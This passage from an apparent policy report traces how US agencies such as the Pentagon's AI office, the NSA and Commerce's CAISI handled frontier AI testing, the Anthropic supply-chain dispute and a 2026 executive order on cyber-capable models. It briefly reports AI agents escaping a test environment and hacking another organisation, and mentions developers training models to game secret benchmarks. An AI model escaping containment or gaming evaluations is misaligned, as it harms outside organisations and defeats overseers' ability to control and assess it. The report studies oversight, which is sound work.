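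The amount of testing also has to vary with the use. A model that makes a serious error in 1 percent of tasks has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 independent tests without one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 error-free tests are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, which may be enough for a first draft of a contract. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 error-free tests. A 90-day pilot might not produce that many, and even 30,000 peacetime tests might be weak evidence of how the model would behave in a war.

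Directive 3000.09 requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that this doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. Someone might assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which could then operate on its own. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before deployment, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. In its annual defense policy act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the department to report each waiver within 30 days.

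The same act gave CDAO a larger testing job. By June 2027, a team led by the office must write a standard method for assessing AI models, and the department must then assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year and isn't used only for research or testing. Basumallik and his colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users and so might not be assessed.

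All these checks deal with narrower harms, such as a weapon that misfires or a network that leaks. Plumb also saw them partly as a way to deploy AI sooner, and called her approach "better brakes make faster trains". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was much less interested in such checks. In a January 2026 strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

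### Four contracts and a lower place in the hierarchy

On 14 July 2025 CDAO awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The $800 million total was a ceiling, so the department may have spent much less. CDAO (2025) said the companies would help it develop AI agents for various missions, and that the awards would broaden the department's use of frontier AI. It credited frontier companies with pioneering work on the technology's benefits and risks, but said the purpose of the contracts was to speed up adoption.

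A month later CDAO stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary. On 14 August Steve Feinberg, who had succeeded Hicks in that post, placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion". Feinberg also gave Michael 90 days to suggest changes to CDAO's founding charter and 120 days to recommend what to do with Advana and Maven.

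CDAO (2025) said the move would "accelerate Department-wide AI transformation". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the armed forces would take it as a sign that AI wasn't a priority. Michael Horowitz, a former defence policy official, saw it as a step away from using AI on a large scale. But an anonymous former official told Breaking Defense that the move could be good news if AI was becoming a normal part of the department's work.

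The two sides disagreed about which arrangement would get AI to the troops sooner. Neither Shanahan nor Horowitz complained that the department would lose an office that independently assessed AI's dangers, presumably because CDAO had never done that.

In January 2026 Hegseth made Michael the department's only chief technology officer, in charge of six innovation bodies including CDAO, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. By late 2026 CDAO had at least its third head in two years. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* lists Cameron Stanley in the post. An office with so little independence and so many changes of leadership would have struggled to take on a new mission even if its staff had wanted one.

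### A committee on artificial general intelligence

Congress then told the department to consider AI systems more advanced than any in existence. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), which became law in December 2025, required the defence secretary to set up a committee to do so by 1 April 2026. An earlier bill, *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee*, had named the committee after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. The final law dropped the term from the committee's name but kept it, undefined, in the committee's duties.

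The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and CDAO's head is one of many members. They have to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than today's, including any that approach or achieve AGI, and for reducing their risks
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI
- assess how adversaries might develop and use advanced AI, and how to defend against it
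- study how such systems would affect military operations and commanders
- propose safeguards against misuse, and ways for people to keep making decisions and to override the AI

The last duty is the closest to testing for loss of control, which Biden had asked only the Institute to do. But the committee is concerned with AI that the department uses or that an enemy uses against it. Congress didn't ask the committee to test American companies' models before release.

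The committee must meet at least every three months and send Congress a report by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public. It closes at the end of 2027. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks pressed Hegseth on the committee's importance for competition with China and asked for a briefing within 60 days, according to *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). By 30 June, Basumallik and his colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed or had met. The department didn't have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the lack of an announcement doesn't prove that it missed the deadline.

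Congress assigned the committee to the department, and there is no public evidence that the department asked for it. Some members of Congress wanted to go further. A proposed amendment from June 2026, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have added an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the work CDAO coordinates.

### The dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Defense Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

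Hegseth's January 2026 memo made this a general policy by requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He titled that section "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

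Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The supply-chain laws are meant for suppliers whose products might let someone spy on or sabotage the government. Hegseth used two of them, and two courts reached different conclusions:

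- On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Judge Rita Lin found that the company couldn't reach into Claude once it was running on national security systems, and that its restrictions existed only on paper. She also noted that the department had gone on negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a risk.
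- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case has a broader definition of risk. The majority held that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that its good intentions made no difference, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the ruling would let the department threaten any supplier that openly enforced its own terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United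 States Department of War* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree to do so.

The courts disagreed about Hegseth's motives, but nobody disputes that he demanded models the military could use for any lawful purpose, with suppliers having no say. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best case for this position, arguing that the military can't plan around a crucial supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That seems a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the department was free to do. It is a much weaker reason to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

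Part of the argument was about reliability, which the department cared about too. Amodei said that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and the department had its own process for deciding when an autonomous weapon was ready. Hegseth wanted the department alone to make that decision. He and Michael handled the dispute, so it is better evidence about the department's leaders than about CDAO's staff.

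### Was AI a capability first?

Halperin's theory suggests that the department behaved as it did because an organisation built to field weapons sees a new technology first as a capability. CDAO's record fits this well. It had been instructed before 2023 to spread AI, and it did so under both presidents. Plumb, whom Biden's administration had appointed, wanted to speed up adoption, and Hegseth told senators it was "AI-first with everything we do", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. The change of president altered how officials talked about responsible AI much more than it altered the office's purpose, which fits poorly with Moe's view that agencies' roles follow politics.

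CDAO's best defense is that it was doing the job it had been given. Congress had told its predecessor to put AI into operation, and Biden assigned the testing of frontier models to other bodies, including the NSA. Testing models for the public's sake would have duplicated their work. On this view, the department's proper share of AI safety was making sure that military AI is reliable, which is a serious responsibility because errors in military AI can kill people.

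This reply explains CDAO's narrow role after Biden divided up the testing in October 2024. It explains less well its role in August 2023, when no agency yet had the job of testing frontier models. Hicks created Task Force Lima without waiting for a presidential order, and she could have asked it to study how the new models might help terrorists as well as soldiers. Her memo mentioned "a variety of related risks", but the five objectives she set were about using the technology responsibly.

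## The National Security Agency and its contest with Commerce over model testing

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, ended up judging how dangerous frontier models were in one area, cyberattacks. The department's AI office never sought to judge the models' dangers. In June 2026 Trump gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models were good enough at hacking to need early government attention. A week later, news emerged that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its evaluations.

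The NSA spies on foreign communications, which includes breaking into foreign computer networks. It also protects National Security Systems, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as the government's most sensitive computers, those that process classified information or support military and intelligence work. These two missions can conflict when NSA staff find an unknown flaw in a widely used program. They can report it to the manufacturer, which makes American computers safer, or keep it secret and use it to spy.

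A model that finds software flaws quickly can help the NSA both secure American networks and enter foreign ones. AI can also sort through intercepted data. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to make some work that now takes days or weeks "much faster". But foreign hackers could use the same models against the networks the NSA protects, and foreign spies could steal or tamper with the AI that American agencies use.

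### A centre for protecting AI

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the agency's AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, a month before Biden signed EO 14110. The centre brought together AI security work the NSA was already doing. There is no public sign that the president or Congress had told the agency to create it, so it counts as a claim of responsibility.

Nakasone mainly claimed responsibility for protecting AI systems from attackers. According to *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), the centre would develop good practice, evaluation methods and ways of managing risk so that national security agencies and defence contractors could adopt AI securely. Nakasone defined AI security as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". An attacker might corrupt the data a model learns from, trick it into a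 harmful action, or get it to disclose a secret.

Nakasone talked about foreign spies and thieves, though "doing the wrong thing" could also describe a model that is dangerous without any attacker. Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reports that the centre followed an NSA study that had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major challenge. MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center* reports that Nakasone also wanted the centre to draw on foreign intelligence and warn companies about threats to their intellectual property.

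The centre published its first guidance in April 2024, together with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The NSA intended it for owners of National Security Systems and for defence contractors that run AI built by someone else (NSA, 2024). One aim was to improve the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems (CISA, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, 2024). For a model that translates intercepted messages, this means preventing outsiders from reading the messages, altering the translations or shutting the model down, but it doesn't cover whether the model could teach a stranger to hack.

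The NSA planned further guidance on several subjects, of which "model testing and red teaming" was the closest to frontier risk. Its next guidance, in May 2025, was on securing the data used to train and run AI systems (NSA (2025)). In July 2026 the agency's public list of press releases about the centre had only three entries, including one about a cybersecurity conference and none about testing models. The centre may have done much more in secret.

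By then the NSA had an assignment on frontier risk. In October 2024 Biden had used NSM-25 to assign the centre classified testing of models' ability to assist cyberattacks, and NSA experts helped the Institute with its cyber tests of OpenAI's o1. But the agency's leaders had not publicly campaigned for that work. General Timothy Haugh, who succeeded Nakasone, told a conference in 2024 that the centre could add value by protecting companies' intellectual property and "defending those models", according to an article on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing.

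The centre became the Super Intelligence Security Center after Trump's renaming order of September 2026. Its web page still defines security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and damage.

### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, the model had found more than 10,000 "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave early access to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence, hoping they could fix the flaws before criminals or foreign governments found them.

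Until then, a security agency's main reason to test a frontier model was to find out whether it might become a dangerous hacking tool. With Mythos, officials also had to worry about who got access first. A defender could use the model to fix a flaw before anyone attacked, while a spy agency could use it to find a way into a foreign network before the owners noticed the flaw. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, which had similar skills, so officials could not treat the problem as limited to one company.

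Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in late April the NSA and CAISI could use Mythos Preview but CISA could not, although it is responsible for defending civilian government networks. The White House was still negotiating with Anthropic. Meanwhile, Cyber Command, the military headquarters that the NSA's director also leads, was building systems that could switch between models from any supplier, including Chinese ones, in case its operators wanted them.

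### From the May agreements to the June order

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which extended Commerce's relationships to most of the leading American developers. The announcement disappeared from CAISI's website days later. According to The Next Web, staff had to remove it without knowing why. Gold reported in *'It feels like early COVID'*, an August CNN article, that the page was removed because the White House said the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign.

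National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate the models instead. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NSA and the other spy agencies. Commerce officials resisted. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Washington Post report by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person who described the dispute as a "knife fight". A third group, aides sympathetic to the AI industry, worried that any government testing would slow American companies down.

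Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reports that people familiar with the draft executive order expected the NSA to run classified tests of models before their release. The agency did not comment publicly, and its spokesperson referred questions to the White House.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the signing a few hours before. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly led the opposition. The cancellation was therefore a victory for the industry's allies, and it left the dispute between Commerce and the intelligence agencies unsettled.

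On 2 June, Trump signed a revised version in private as Executive Order 14409. Three days later he cancelled NSM-25, which had made Commerce the companies' main contact for testing.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

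Accounts differ on how far the restrictions went. Gizmodo expected CAISI to continue its evaluations internally and keep working with other agencies. Gold, writing two months later, reports that CAISI also had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of interagency meetings. Both could be true at different times. The White House finished preparing the new testing system in August, but the pause seems to have continued after that, since CAISI was still withholding its research in November.

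### How a model becomes "covered"

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary system for what Trump called "covered frontier models". It works as follows:

1. **The benchmark.** The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They had to consult several White House officials and the commerce secretary, who would act through NIST's director.
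2. **The decision.** The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered. The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Department of War.
3. **The request.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will be covered.
4. **Access.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
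5. **Early users.** The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as infrastructure operators strengthen their defences.

The NSA builds the benchmark with others, although Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) gives the impression that it does so alone. The NSA's special power is in the second step, where its director makes "such a determination." That phrase is slightly ambiguous, because it could refer to the threshold for covered models as well as to the decision about a particular model. Trump included Commerce among the departments to consult about the benchmark but did not name it for the decision.

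The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, the government's access could start on 2 August, 60 days before the public release. If the company had no partners in mind, the order would give it no clear date to count from.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Officials therefore can't use the order to block a release, but they keep their powers under other laws, such as the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic ten days later.

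The system covers only models that are capable hackers, so it would miss a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent but was not good at hacking. The benchmark also measures what a model can do when asked, not what it might do unprompted. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a system of several AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked into another organisation, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents. A hacking benchmark might show that a model had the skill to do this, but not how likely it was to try.

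Trump provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it was unclear what resources the benchmark would need and which organisations should do the technical work. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The Treasury had not specifically requested funding for it in 2027.

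### How the draft differed

The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the order Trump rejected in May and the one he signed. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to reduce to 14. The draft also listed NIST's director as someone to consult, while the signed order names the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director.

Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. It could also help security, because trusted partners would include organisations that needed the model to find flaws in their own systems, and 90 days of government access could have made them wait longer for it. But the shorter period gives testers less time to discover what the model can do.

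The seemingly minor change to the consultation list suggests that Commerce's leaders were defending the department's position. Under the draft, White House and intelligence officials could have dealt directly with the head of NIST. The final wording added Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who could take disagreements to the president, but it gave him no vote on which models were covered.

The Next Web describes a draft that would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required companies to submit reports. Trump's final order does neither, which is hard to reconcile with BGR's finding that the draft and the final order were nearly the same. BGR's account is more specific about the wording and seems more reliable, but several drafts may have circulated. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war when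 practically the same document was signed anyway". He noted that companies still feared the voluntary system would become compulsory.

### Who should test the models

The NSA's strongest claim is that its staff know more about hacking than anyone at Commerce. They can compare a model's performance with what Russian or Chinese hackers can already do, much of which is secret. Two models with similar scores on a difficult set of public challenges may differ in how much they would help a foreign intelligence service, because one may have found a method that the service lacks. CAISI would struggle to tell the difference without the NSA's help.

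But testing a language model takes different skills from hacking. Testers must choose representative tasks, give the model suitable tools and judge whether it could have done better with more time. Some people told Gold that CAISI was the only agency with the right staff, though it had only about 30 people. It had also completed dozens of evaluations, and its work covered biological and chemical dangers far from the NSA's expertise. CAISI and the NSA were already working together.

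Secrecy has advantages in cyber testing. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them. A public benchmark might also reveal which flaws and techniques the NSA knows about. But people told Gold that the agency's rules for handling sensitive information could make it harder for testers to work with companies.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. A threshold set too low would cover ordinary models, and one set too high would miss dangerous ones. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, complained that companies can't see or contest the benchmark. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." The label carries no legal penalty, but it could affect how customers and officials treat a model.

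The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related objection that the NSA helps set the standard and then judges models against it without outside checks. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The centres could catch technical errors because they have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which might make them reluctant to criticise the NSA.

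Commerce officials argued that companies would cooperate less if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see safety testing as a weapon. Foreign customers might well distrust a model that US intelligence agencies had examined, particularly when those agencies also wanted to use it for hacking. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the week that Trump signed the order. But the NSA was among the few agencies with early access to Mythos Preview, so its involvement had not deterred Anthropic. The risk to cooperation is probably greater for companies with many foreign government customers, and it would grow if testing became a routine condition of release.

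A spy agency is also a poor source of public information. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued that outside researchers could build on its findings, and that its reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. Suppressing those reports is the hardest to justify, because anyone can download and test DeepSeek's models.

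Budd asked that CAISI work with the NSA rather than replace it, and praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise." Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had said in May that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking, and that Commerce should take part too. Having both take part is the most sensible arrangement because it would use the NSA's knowledge of real attacks without making the public depend on an agency that can disclose very little.

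A shared arrangement would still have the weaknesses of a voluntary one. The Congressional Research Service points out that important developers could refuse to participate and that 30 days might be too short to find a problem. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of models and software flaws in government systems would give attackers a valuable target.

### Access to "all the models"

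The White House finished the testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. Gold found that companies were still unsure which models it covered. The White House had told major developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a serious gap because testing before release is especially valuable for these models, which a developer cannot withdraw once people have copied them.

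On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He said many conversations with frontier companies were under way. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, he didn't name the companies or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks.

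Kosiba seems to have been talking about using models at least as much as about judging their dangers. He described a "transformative change" in what they could do and promised that people would check that the NSA used them lawfully. The agency was already trying out versions of Mythos for both of its missions. Officials told the New York Times that it was testing the defences of American military networks and how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

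The NSA was doing so despite Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic, because it had exceptions that let it continue. The export controls in June were more disruptive. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, even though the NSA had reportedly pressed for such controls itself. An agency that depends on a model for its operations has a reason to keep it available, even when its testers think it is dangerous for others to have access.

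### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The week before, he had hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord to police their own AI development. The task force's job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and protect the public's interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others.

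The Super Intelligence Force's members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and Bessent are also members. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Clayton's appointment may be less of a success for the intelligence agencies, which had sought a larger role since May, than it looks. A task force that consults religious groups is very different from the evaluation centre that Cairncross's office had proposed. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton's new job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. He was also an unusual spy chief, having been a federal prosecutor and the chairman of the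 Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He had become intelligence director only on 3 August (ODNI, *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence*, 2026). Trump may have chosen him more for his experience with companies than for the agencies he oversaw.

CAISI's staff did not move to the NSA or to Clayton's office. The contest weakened Commerce, but much of the control it lost seems to have gone to the president's aides, through the staff's informal line to the White House.

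### A late claim or an older mission?

The NSA's role in frontier AI grew mostly because models became good at breaking into computer networks and defending them. That work had been central to the agency for decades, so one can easily define its "essence", in Halperin's sense, without looking at what it later did about AI. Halperin's theory predicts that the NSA would take responsibility for the cyber part of frontier risk and leave the rest. It did, and there is no public sign that it sought to test models for biological weapons or loss-of-control risks.

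The NSA first claimed responsibility for protecting AI systems, a new version of its defensive work. Nakasone set up the AI Security Center to do this before Biden assigned any tasks under EO 14110. A year later, Biden told the agency to test models for their hacking abilities. In 2026 Trump also gave it the power to decide which models needed special handling, a much larger role than running tests.

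It is less clear whether the NSA asked for that power. Mythos showed that the danger was serious, and weeks later Commerce formalised its relationships with three more companies. Under Maor's reputation theory, these are the two triggers that should provoke an agency to assert its authority. But the public push came from Cairncross's office in the White House, and the centre it proposed would have been under the Director of National Intelligence, not the NSA. The NSA's reported lobbying for export controls and Kosiba's statement in August are better evidence that the agency wanted more influence, though by August it already had the role.

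The details of the NSA's budget are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether its funding for AI testing grew. An increase would support Niskanen's view that agencies pursue money. Outsiders can see only that Trump's order came without new funds and that the NSA was still eager to get the models.

The incidents of July 2026, in which AI systems hacked real organisations without anyone telling them to, gave the NSA a good opportunity to claim more responsibility. They involved both hacking, which is the agency's speciality, and loss of control. The NSA could have asked to test whether models attack on their own initiative as well as whether they can attack on request, but there is no public evidence that it did.

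## Agencies that kept to existing law or stepped back

Unlike the NSA, the agencies that enforce consumer and civil rights law had no older mission closely linked to frontier risk, and they kept to the harms they already policed. The State Department's nonproliferation bureau came closer to addressing frontier risk when it paid for a study of how AI might cause a catastrophe, but it then distanced itself from the findings.

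### Old laws for new software

In April 2023, six months before Biden signed EO 14110, the heads of four enforcement bodies announced that existing law covered AI. They were Rohit Chopra of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Kristen Clarke of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, Charlotte Burrows of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and Lina Khan of the FTC. Their *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* listed what each body had already done.

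| Body | What it enforces | Earlier work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Consumer finance law | Told lenders that a model's complexity doesn't excuse breaking credit laws |
| Civil Rights Division | Bans on discrimination in housing, lending, voting and other areas | Told a court that the Fair Housing Act covers software that screens tenants |
| EEOC | Bans on discrimination at work | Explained how disability law applies to hiring software |
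| FTC | Bans on unfair or deceptive business practices | Made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected |

The four officials were mainly worried about discrimination, which they thought could come from skewed data, from models whose workings nobody could inspect, or from developers who misunderstood how customers would use their products. They didn't mention weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control. The closest they came was repeating an FTC warning that a company might break the law by deploying AI before assessing and reducing its risks, which could cover almost any danger if read broadly.

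The statement had no legal force, and its signatories asked for no new money or powers. By the five measures used for every case, they acted before anyone assigned them the work, but they addressed narrower harms. They were defending their existing work against the idea that new technology put a company outside their jurisdiction.

### Rite Aid and Rytr

The FTC applied existing law to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for shoplifters. According to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the system wrongly tagged customers, particularly women and people of colour. The commission charged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, in breach of section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. It also accused the company of violating an earlier settlement, according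 to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to monitor any later system for certain risks. It denied the allegations about the technology, telling Supermarket News that it had run a pilot in a limited number of stores and ended it more than three years earlier.

The case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, was harder to make. It was one of five cases the FTC announced in September 2024 as "Operation AI Comply". According to the law firm Reed Smith, FTC staff described three of the five as old-fashioned deceptive business opportunities. Rytr's tool could write customer reviews, and some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. The FTC argued that Rytr was giving people the means to deceive consumers, and that offering such a service was unfair in itself. Rytr settled, and the final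 order in December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews. Two commissioners, including Andrew Ferguson, dissented.

All four signatories of the joint statement had left office by early February 2025. That April, Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral hurts one group more than another. Biased software often discriminates this way, without anyone intending it. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

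Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, reversed the Rytr settlement on 22 December 2025. Inside Privacy calls this the first FTC action to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan, which had directed the commission to review orders that burdened AI innovation. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commission found that the original complaint had not identified any published false review or shown that Rytr knew its customers were deceiving people. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

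This objection is reasonable, but the FTC also cited the president's policy as a reason to drop the case. It promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or lie about what their AI can do. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the FTC to require evidence of consumer harm before calling an AI product unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*).

### Did their laws keep them away from frontier risk?

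Existing law largely limits what three of the four bodies can do about AI safety and security. The EEOC needs an applicant or employee who has suffered discrimination, the CFPB's powers concern financial products, and the Civil Rights Division enforces bans on discrimination. None could do much about a model that explains how to make a nerve agent unless Congress gave them new responsibilities.

The FTC had more room. Its founding law lets it act against a business practice that seriously harms consumers or is "likely" to, provided that they can't reasonably avoid the harm and the benefits don't outweigh it. The word "likely" means that the commission doesn't have to wait for a victim. Suppose it had tried to use this test against the developer of the nerve agent model:

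1. **Injury.** The FTC would have to show that releasing the model was likely to cause serious harm. The developer's own safety tests might help, but a small chance of a huge disaster is hard to describe as "likely".
2. **Avoidability.** This part would be easy. People can't protect themselves from a poisoning that a stranger is planning.
3. **Benefits.** The developer would point to millions of customers who use the model for ordinary work.

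The FTC's other argument against Rytr would not have helped, because it covers people who supply the means of deceiving consumers, and a poisoner need not deceive anyone. The FTC would have a simpler case if a company advertised its model as safe after its own tests had shown otherwise. It could then charge the company with deception, but the company might satisfy the commission by changing the advertisement without changing the model.

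The FTC would probably have struggled to win an unfairness case about frontier risk, even before the Rytr reversal. But there is no public sign that it tried one or asked Congress for clearer authority. Its chair knew about the issue, since the State Department's study lists Khan among prominent people who had warned of existential risks from AI. Biden had also encouraged independent regulators to consider using their existing powers. The FTC's restraint therefore looks partly like a choice, though an understandable one for an agency with plenty of ordinary fraud to pursue.

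### The State Department's $250,000 study

The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation worked to stop the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, partly through treaties and export control policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN)*. The bureau became interested in AI through Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gave officials technical briefings.

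Two of Gladstone's founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had been briefing the government since 2021. They told TIME, in *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, that many officials agreed the risks were serious but said another team or department was responsible. In late 2021 they found the nonproliferation bureau, which already dealt with dangers from emerging technologies.

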